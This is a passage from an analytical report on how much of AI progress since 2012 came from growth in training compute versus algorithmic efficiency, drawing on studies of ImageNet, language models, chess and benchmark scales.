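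Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth once they reach about nine months. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than that don't make economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. It finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing else made up the difference, annual growth in frontier compute would fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6.

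If training time stopped growing, developers could use more chips to keep frontier compute rising fivefold a year, but chip supply is growing more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. To sustain fivefold growth, the largest run's share of new chip capacity would have to double every year.

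Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that over ten years, more efficient hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute 12-fold, lower numerical precision cut it eightfold, and longer training runs cut it fourfold. Power demand still roughly doubled each year. Two of these savings have little room left to grow, since training runs are approaching their practical maximum length and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chipmakers can keep gaining speed by lowering precision.

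On its dashboard, Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030. If spending after that grew only as fast as the economy, and performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, training compute would again double about every two years.

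## How much of the progress since 2012 came from compute

Models have improved both because they were trained with more compute and because researchers found methods that need less of it. The usual way of dividing the credit attributes about 60% of the combined gain in language models since 2014 to training compute. Other reasonable ways of dividing it give compute anywhere from about a quarter to more than 100%, partly because some of the most important new methods only help at large scale.

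### Growth accounting with effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Researchers combine efficiency with training compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

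A model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2014, has an effective compute of 10²² FLOP in 2014 terms. It should perform about as well as a 2014 design trained with 10²² FLOP.

Growth accounting divides the growth of effective compute between its two factors. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up:

compute's share = log(growth in training compute) / log(growth in effective compute)

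Published growth rates can illustrate compute's share of progress. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency has grown 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year. The base-ten logarithms of the rates are 0.64 and 0.43, which sum to 1.07, so compute's share is 0.64 / 1.07, or 60%.

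The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute's share of the progress is 45% if the halving time is 4.5 months and 72% if it is 14.3 months. All of these are shares of the progress itself, not of its speed-up after 2012.

The efficiency term is the weak point of this method. Researchers can count the operations in a training run, but they usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they estimate it as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity as the economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate for algorithms.

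### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Efficiency is easiest to measure when performance stays fixed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which meant the correct label had to be among a model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs. They trained later image classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

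EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the seven years between the two networks, the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper over that period.

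The exact factor depends on some minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks adjusted their step size during training, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient.

Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the 300,000-fold increase in training compute that OpenAI reported by the 25-fold efficiency gain that researchers had achieved by 2018. The result is a 7.5-million-fold increase, and training compute accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. That share depends on how AlphaGo Zero's compute is counted, which is disputed. If only the program's weight updates are counted, training compute grew 1,400-fold and its share drops to 69%.

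Hernandez and Brown think the 25-fold gain is probably too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Scaling up an older method to the same accuracy might have taken far more compute, and they suggest that such new capabilities could add a further 100-fold gain or more. Including a further factor of 100 would reduce compute's share from 80% to 62%. Progress was also faster in machine translation, where a 2017 Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

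Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results instead of retraining old networks. They estimate that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. They divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings. By this measure, algorithms contributed about as much as compute. According to a later summary by Ho and colleagues, algorithms explained 25% to 70% of the gains, compute 30% to 55% and larger datasets 10% to 30%.

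### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The main evidence on language models is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected models that had been tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, and 231 of them came with enough information to use. The tests measure a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token. The study starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of the model and its dataset:

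loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by an efficiency gain that grows at a constant rate each year. Effective data is defined the same way, with its own efficiency gain. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so effective parameters and effective data together determine effective compute. The 6 is the product of the factors of 2 and 3 in the AlexNet calculation. The growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of the two efficiency gains.

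Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation. They tested each one by leaving out a model, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting its result. Their preferred version gives the halving time of 8.4 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Over 2014 to 2023, these rates imply a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, alongside a roughly million-fold increase in training compute, which makes compute's share of the progress 58%. However, the data contain no direct example of an algorithmic gain that large, or even of a 10,000-fold one. Observing one would require training an early design with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody had a reason to do.

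The study also used Shapley values to compare pairs of models. The first column of shares combines the contributions of larger models and larger datasets, since both take more compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

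(Recurrent networks process text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an improved version that dominated language modelling before the Transformer.)

Most of these shares are well above 58%, for two reasons. They are shares of the fall in predicted perplexity, a measure derived from loss, rather than of the logarithm of effective compute. They also come from comparisons between particular models, and GPT-3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Across all the model pairs in the study, compute's share ranges from about 60% to 95%.

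The study may greatly overstate algorithmic progress. Better training text also reduces the amount of compute a model needs, and the equation can't separate its effect from that of better methods. A more basic problem is that compute and algorithms improved together, so the data contain few old designs trained with a lot of compute or new designs trained with very little. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this correlation might cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. That would make the gain about 2,200-fold and raise compute's share of progress from 58% to 64%. The share changes only modestly because a tenfold error is small next to the million-fold growth in compute.

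### Chess, weather and other fields

Computing power has been just as important in some fields with a longer record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field.

The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, so it would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained in an average year. The other fields also made steady gains from exponential growth in computing power. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power improved three-day predictions by a third of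 a degree.

These results are not directly comparable with the shares for AI training. In chess, the computing power mostly goes into searching for moves during a game, not into training. A regression on computing power alone also attributes to it any gains from software that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess to computing power and 12% to everything else, but they also cite a study that suggests software played a larger role. It found that a modern chess program running on a 1994-era personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him, came later and needed far more computing power.

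### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growth accounting assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models with older and newer components.

The researchers first replaced individual components of a small Transformer, such as its optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) or the way it encodes word order. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they did not test, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

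The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and measured how quickly loss fell as compute (C) increased. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can eliminate, the results followed two power laws:

- LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its advantage grows with compute. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

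A second improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, also becomes more valuable with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The error in the old rule matters little at the scale where OpenAI tested it, but more in larger runs.

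Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6. The gains from the first two depend on the amount of compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20-fold.

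The large-scale figures are extrapolations. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level is roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the tested range. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, 35,860-fold, even with the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, since researchers have spent much more effort on tuning Transformers. The finding that LSTMs fall further behind with scale is more secure than the size of the total gain, because their disadvantage grew within the tested range.

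(Gundlach and colleagues say their total falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. The real gap is probably larger, because their total covers 11 years and the 22,000-fold figure corresponds to about ten. Over 11 years, a halving time of 8.4 months would produce a gain of about 54,000-fold, or 16 times their total.)

### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, compute and algorithms each need the other, and no formula can say which of them caused the joint gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

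capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. Raising A tenfold changes nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. Raising T tenfold increases capability tenfold, and raising both increases it 100-fold. If compute grows first, each input appears to contribute a factor of ten, so compute gets 50% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve first, they appear to contribute nothing, so compute gets 100%. Shapley values average the shares from the two orders, which gives compute 75%. This average is a convention for splitting the joint gain and doesn't measure what each input would have achieved alone.

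The same ambiguity affects the real estimates. Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.1-fold a year implies that training compute grew about 5.5-million-fold over 11 years. If the 3,360-fold efficiency gain is counted separately, compute accounts for 66% of the progress. But most of that efficiency gain would not have been possible without more compute, and crediting that part to compute raises its share to 96%.

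One could equally say that the extra compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. With less compute, they might have put more effort into methods that work well in small runs. In that case, the small gains measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP understate what algorithmic research could have delivered.

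Because efficiency gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on the base method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, though this apparent progress requires no new invention. The same models stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout, so measured progress against that base is zero.

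### A common scale for benchmarks

Studies of language models up to 2023 mostly measured how well models predict text. Later work uses tests of knowledge and reasoning, but individual tests become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best predict the scores. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

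To separate compute from algorithms, the researchers assumed that capability depends on the natural logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should mainly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

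This is more than twice the rate in the 2024 study, so it attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and about 0.30 of that came from algorithms, which leaves about 46% for compute. The estimate is very uncertain, because k varied so much between the Llama generations that the annual reduction in required compute could be anything from 1-fold to 50-fold. Compute's share is about 53% using only Llama 2, and about 27% using only Llama 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help less.

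Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale, so they assumed that the gains do not. Their training totals also leave out the computation a reasoning model uses while answering, so if the sample includes any such models, they count the benefit of that computation as algorithmic progress.

### The best model or the cheapest

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. It used a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Its regression relates each model's score to its training compute, release period and developer. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures each company's own techniques. The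 regression attributes the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

The regression uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a score to its distance from 100%. The table splits the change in log-odds for two comparisons, one following the best model at each time and the other following the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% after a correction for guessing.

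| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best model, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model cancels part of it. For the smallest model, compute's contribution is negative. Minitron used about a fiftieth as much as Flan-UL2, and better techniques made up the difference. Compute appears to be almost everything in a study of record scores and worse than nothing in a study of falling costs, although both results come from the same regression. (The compute totals leave out any larger "teacher" model that helped to train a smaller one. Mertens and colleagues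 count the use of teachers among a developer's techniques.)

The result for the best model, GPT-4.5, depends on a doubtful figure for its training compute. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, based on unofficial estimates. That is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, still almost 90% of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models whose compute estimates came from the same source, and compute remained the main driver of record scores.

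A larger uncertainty comes from assuming that compute helps equally at every model size. In separate regressions for major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among smaller models but 0.47 among larger ones. If the slope for larger models is used, the growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement instead of all of it.

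These separate regressions also offer some independent support for scale-dependent progress. In the full sample, shared algorithmic progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Applying the same formula to the separate regressions gives about 51 times for larger models and 1.7 times for smaller ones. But each regression covers only 61 models, and the estimate for smaller models is too imprecise to rule out zero progress.

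Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. This is consistent with its dominant role among record-setting models. The 32% describes differences in score between models, whereas growth accounting measures what contributed to the rise in scores over time. Most of the 809 models were never meant to set records, and models released at the same time differ in their data, purpose and fine-tuning.

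The result also depends on the units of the score. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. Shared algorithmic progress added 0.7 to the log-odds, whether it came first or last. In percentage points, that contribution is about 16 points if it comes first, when scores are in the middle of the range, but only about 11 if it comes last, when there is less room to improve.

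## Whether the break explains the faster progress

Faster growth in training compute probably explains much of the speed-up in AI progress after 2012, but nobody has measured how much. Measuring this would require knowing how fast algorithms improved before 2012, and the efficiency studies start too late to show that. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because better algorithms gave laboratories a reason to buy more compute and new ways to use it.

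### Two different shares

Compute's share of progress since 2012 is not the same as its share of the speed-up. Let c be the growth of training compute and a the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude a year:

share of progress = c after / (c after + a after)

share of speed-up = (c after − c before) / [(c after − c before) + (a after − a before)]

Sevilla and colleagues' growth rates imply that c was 0.17 before 2010 and has been 0.64 since. For language models since 2012, a is about 0.43, so compute accounts for about 60% of progress. Compute's share of the speed-up also depends on a before the break. Compute explains the entire speed-up if algorithmic efficiency was already growing at 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, and 52% if it was not growing at all. If algorithms improved faster before the break than after it, compute's share exceeds 100%, because faster compute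 growth also offset the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

The case for crediting compute with the whole speed-up rests on four premises:

1. Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010 to 2012.
2. A tenfold increase in compute bought as much progress before the break as after it.
3. Algorithms and data would not have improved faster without the extra compute.
4. Better algorithms did not cause the growth in compute.

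The evidence for the first premise is strong. The growth rate rose almost fourfold, and the change would still appear even if the early data contained large errors. The main gap is that these figures leave out experiments, so the compute used to develop new methods may have grown differently.

### What extra compute bought before 2012

Chess and Go have long records of how hardware affected skill. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware. Progress was smooth from the 1960s until the last five years of the data, which suggests that the value of extra compute was fairly stable. Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades, but each doubling of hardware added fewer Elo points than the one before. Both games are imperfect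 guides because the computing power again went mostly into search, not training.

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a Google experiment that provides more direct evidence about learning systems. The researchers trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns features by trying to reconstruct its input, on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The researchers checked whether any single unit had learned to detect faces, human bodies or cats.

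The researchers ran older methods on the same 1,000 machines for three days. As a comparison that required no training, they also tested 100,000 random image patches as simple filters and kept the best one.

| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "absent" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best random patch | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Older autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
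| Older autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| K-means, a clustering method | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Google's network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.6% |

On faces, all three older methods did worse than the best random patch. On bodies and cats, they beat it by at most three points. Adding layers to the older autoencoder improved its score only on cats. These methods evidently gained little from a thousand machines, which counts against the second premise. However, the researchers had designed the winning network and may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. They also ran K-means on smaller images to save computation.

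Other older methods gained much more from extra compute. Cireşan's group achieved its 2010 results on handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network since the 1980s. It added larger networks, GPUs and many artificially distorted copies of the training images. The result suggests that at least one old algorithm had been limited by a lack of compute, and that researchers could have made some of the later gains earlier.

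If the second premise is false, part of the speed-up came from better returns to compute instead of more compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute produced half as much progress before the break as after it. Faster growth at the old returns would then explain about 42% of the speed-up in progress that came from compute, and higher returns at the old growth rate would explain 15%. The rest would require both changes together.

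### A test at AlexNet's level of compute

Google's network, the Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner, also allows a rough comparison with AlexNet. Epoch AI dates it to July 2012, when it was presented at a conference, and lists its training compute as 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's. If compute alone had produced AlexNet's success, Google's network should have done about as well.

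The best-known results of AlexNet and Google's network come from different tasks. AlexNet's first guess was correct for just over 60% of test photographs in 1,000 categories, according to the paper that introduced it, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Google's network reached 15.8% on about 22,000 categories, where random guessing would score less than 0.005%. Most of the difference between those scores could come from the number of categories.

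Both teams also used the 2009 version of ImageNet, which has about nine million images in 10,000 categories. Each team trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, although the two teams did not split the images identically.

| System | Correct first guesses, about 10,000 categories |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result cited by Google's team | 16.7% |
| Google's network, trained only on ImageNet labels | 16.1% |
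| Google's network, with unsupervised pretraining | 19.2% |
| Best earlier result cited by AlexNet's developers | 21.9% |
| AlexNet, with one extra layer | 32.6% |

AlexNet was far more accurate than Google's network. The amount of labelled data can't explain the difference, because both networks were trained on about 4.5 million labelled images. Google's network was also trained on millions of unlabelled images, which raised its accuracy by only three percentage points.

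AlexNet's convolutional layers reused the same filters across the whole image, so it needed only 60 million parameters, while Google's network learned separate filters for each position and needed a billion. AlexNet also used units whose output keeps rising with their input instead of levelling off, which speeds up training, and it used a new method to stop the network from memorising its examples.

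The compute in this comparison is less equal than it appears from Epoch AI's totals, because AlexNet's total is for the 1,000-category version. If the larger version was also trained for 90 passes through its images, it needed at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost three times the total for Google's network.

The total for Google's network is uncertain too. It matches what ten passes through the YouTube images would require:

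1 billion connections × 10 million images × 10 passes × 6 = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Le and colleagues don't report how many passes the network made, but the total compute can also be estimated from their hardware. OpenAI assumed that ordinary processors run at 17% of their peak speed during training. At that rate, if each core had a peak speed of 10 billion operations per second, three days on 16,000 cores would come to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 12 times Epoch AI's figure. The true number is probably lower, because Google's team reserved some cores for reading data and communicating with other machines.

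Google's network may therefore have used anywhere from a third as much compute as the larger AlexNet to about four times as much. Across that range, the comparison supports only the conclusion that a very large training run was not enough to match AlexNet without a suitable design. It doesn't show how well AlexNet's design would have done with the compute typical of 2009. A single pair of systems also can't show what share of the speed-up came from algorithms.

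### Whether algorithms and data were already speeding up

The third premise requires evidence of how fast algorithms improved before 2012, which the main studies of neural networks do not provide. Hernandez and Brown's OpenAI study starts from AlexNet's accuracy, which no earlier entrant in the ImageNet competition had reached, and the data in the language model study by Ho and colleagues begin in 2012. Both studies can show how fast efficiency grew after the break, but not whether it grew faster than before.

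A lower target would solve part of this problem. Researchers could rebuild the winning ImageNet entries of 2010 and 2011, count their operations and measure how much compute later systems needed to match them. But efficiency gains depend on the test as well as on scale, and a single efficiency figure hides these differences. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that an innovation can save more compute on a narrow benchmark than on a broad one.

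The best available substitute is Grace's survey of six areas, including chess, Go, physics simulation and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Assuming that the same ratio held for training compute before 2010 gives the two middle rows below.

| Growth in efficiency before the break | Growth in effective compute before the break | Compute's share of the speed-up |
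|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5× a year | 52% |
| Half as fast as training compute | 1.8× a year | 58% |
| As fast as training compute | 2.2× a year | 65% |
| As fast as since 2012 | 4.0× a year | 100% |

Effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year since the break, so the size of the speed-up to explain also depends on the choice of row. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate rose more than sixfold in the top row and 1.8-fold in the bottom row.

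The middle rows are rough because Grace often had to estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the likely effect of hardware from the total. She also warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her 50% to 100% range "with low confidence". The ratio may also have differed for neural networks, which were not typical of machine learning at the time.

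Her findings on machine learning do not settle the question. Accuracy gains in several areas had shrunk over recent decades, while some vision tasks had recently improved faster. But she published in December 2013, so the recent improvement may include AlexNet and its successors. She also notes that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on another.

The ImageNet competition illustrates her point. The table shows the share of test photographs for which the winner's five best guesses did not include the correct label, counting only entries that used no outside training data.

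| Year | Winner's error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

Progress was fastest in 2012 when measured in percentage points, and in 2014 and 2015 when measured proportionally. Both measures show faster progress after 2011. But the competition began in 2010, so the record contains only one year of improvement before AlexNet, which is too little to establish an earlier trend.

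The competition also suggests that algorithms improved quickly after 2012. Epoch AI lists GoogLeNet, Google's winning network in 2014, at 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, only about three times AlexNet's total. The error fell by almost 60% between them, while compute doubled about every 14 months, much more slowly than the overall trend. The runner-up in 2014 was VGG, from the University of Oxford, which used about eight times as much compute as GoogLeNet. (These totals are for single networks, and the competition entries combined several.)

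Larger datasets are another possible cause. Researchers had few large collections of labelled photographs before ImageNet appeared in 2009. By 2011 it contained about 14 million images in 22,000 categories. People labelled the images, so the dataset did not depend on more training compute, but researchers needed enough compute to make full use of it. Le and colleagues observed in 2011 that researchers typically shrank their datasets and models so that training would finish in a practical time, and that deep learning systems usually worked with images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

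### Better algorithms as a cause of compute growth

The fourth premise is probably false, because both conditions for larger training runs, parallel training and the expectation of better results, depended on algorithms.

The scale of Google's 2011 network depended heavily on software and design. Each unit connected only to a small region of the layer below, so machines handling different parts of an image needed to exchange little data. This let Google's team split one copy of the network across 169 machines. They trained five copies at once, each on a different part of the data, and a central set of servers combined the results. The copies did not wait for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. Without these techniques, the team could not have used most of the 1,000 machines to train a single model.

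OpenAI noted that massive compute sometimes only reveals the weaknesses of current algorithms. It suggested that growth before 2012 was likely slow because researchers were limited in how much compute they could use and were reluctant to spend more on scaling up experiments. Better algorithms could ease both constraints.

Before AlexNet, researchers lacked evidence that a large convolutional network would work, and they lacked software that could train one quickly. Money was not the obstacle, since AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Once AlexNet worked, other researchers had good reason to spend more on their own networks.

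If algorithms caused much of the growth in compute, growth accounting describes where the gains came from but doesn't identify what started them. If researchers had discovered deep learning but training compute had kept growing at its old pace, progress would have been much slower, so the extra compute was important. If large budgets had been available but nobody had found methods that could use them, developers would have had little reason to spend the money. Progress would then have lacked both the better algorithms and most of the growth in compute. Compute and algorithms can therefore each be necessary for most of the speed-up, and if each one's contribution is measured by how much of the speed-up would be lost without it, the two can add up to more than 100%.

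Growth in compute also contributed to better algorithms, because it let researchers test more ideas and use methods that were previously too slow. EfficientNet-b0, the network that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, came from an automated search that tested many candidate designs. Gains can also spread to other fields. Erdil and colleagues found a jump in the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish in 2020, when its developers added methods based on neural networks. Efficiency studies would count these gains as algorithmic progress, although the gains depended partly on earlier growth in compute.

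This may help explain why Grace found algorithmic gains about as large as hardware gains in such different fields. If better hardware regularly makes new algorithms practical, faster growth in compute would also speed up algorithmic progress, and the accounting shares in the earlier table would understate the effect of the break. If algorithms instead caused most of the growth in compute, those shares would overstate the break's importance as an independent cause.

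### Compute above the old trend

Comparing the actual trend with the counterfactual one shows how much extra compute could explain the faster progress. The calculation below uses the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for each start date and follows both trends to the start of 2022.

| | Break at the start of 2010 | Break at the start of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before and after the break | 21.3 and 5.6 months | 19.6 and 5.7 months |
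| Growth to 2022 at the old pace | 110× | 70× |
| Growth to 2022 at the new pace | 55 million× | 2.2 million× |
| Excess over the old pace | 500,000× | 31,000× |
| Part of logarithmic growth above the old pace | 74% | 71% |

Moving the start date by two years changes the excess by a factor of 16, mainly because the trends have less time to diverge. The percentage barely changes because the length of the period cancels out:

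part above the old pace = 1 − (new doubling time / old doubling time)

The result would be the same after one year or 50. Choosing 2010 or 2012 as the start date affects it only by changing the fitted doubling times, which are similar for both dates.

Both percentages describe the growth of compute, which is one input to progress, so neither is a share of progress. The formula doesn't include how well models performed. The extra growth would make up 74% of the growth in compute whether algorithms had improved a millionfold since 2010 or not at all. The 500,000-fold excess doesn't measure progress either, because performance doesn't rise in proportion to compute.

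Assuming algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, compute growth above the old pace accounts for 44% of the growth in effective compute since 2010. Compute growth at the old pace accounts for 16%, and algorithms for the remaining 40%. With the 2012 doubling times, the 44% becomes 42%. These percentages are shares of total progress, so they don't measure how much each factor contributed to the speed-up.

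If the old trend had continued, the average notable model at the start of 2022 would have used about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP if the break is dated to 2010, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if it is dated to 2012. Both figures are below AlexNet's total. If the compute used by the largest model had grown at the old rate from its 2010 level, it would have reached 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by September 2022, slightly less than the original Transformer used in 2017.

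AI could still have made progress if training compute had stayed on the old trend. With the methods of 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took only about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would have been within the training compute of an average model in 2022. But researchers found those methods while compute was growing rapidly, and it is uncertain how many they would have found without that growth.

### Consequences for estimates of research returns

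The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much research it takes to improve algorithms. Erdil and colleagues study an equation that economists use to relate technical progress to research:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, I is the amount of research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress at a given moment, while β measures how much harder further gains become as the technology improves. The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research effort. When efficiency and research both grow at steady rates, it has a simple interpretation:

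r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, this method gives an r of about 0.27, because productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15%.

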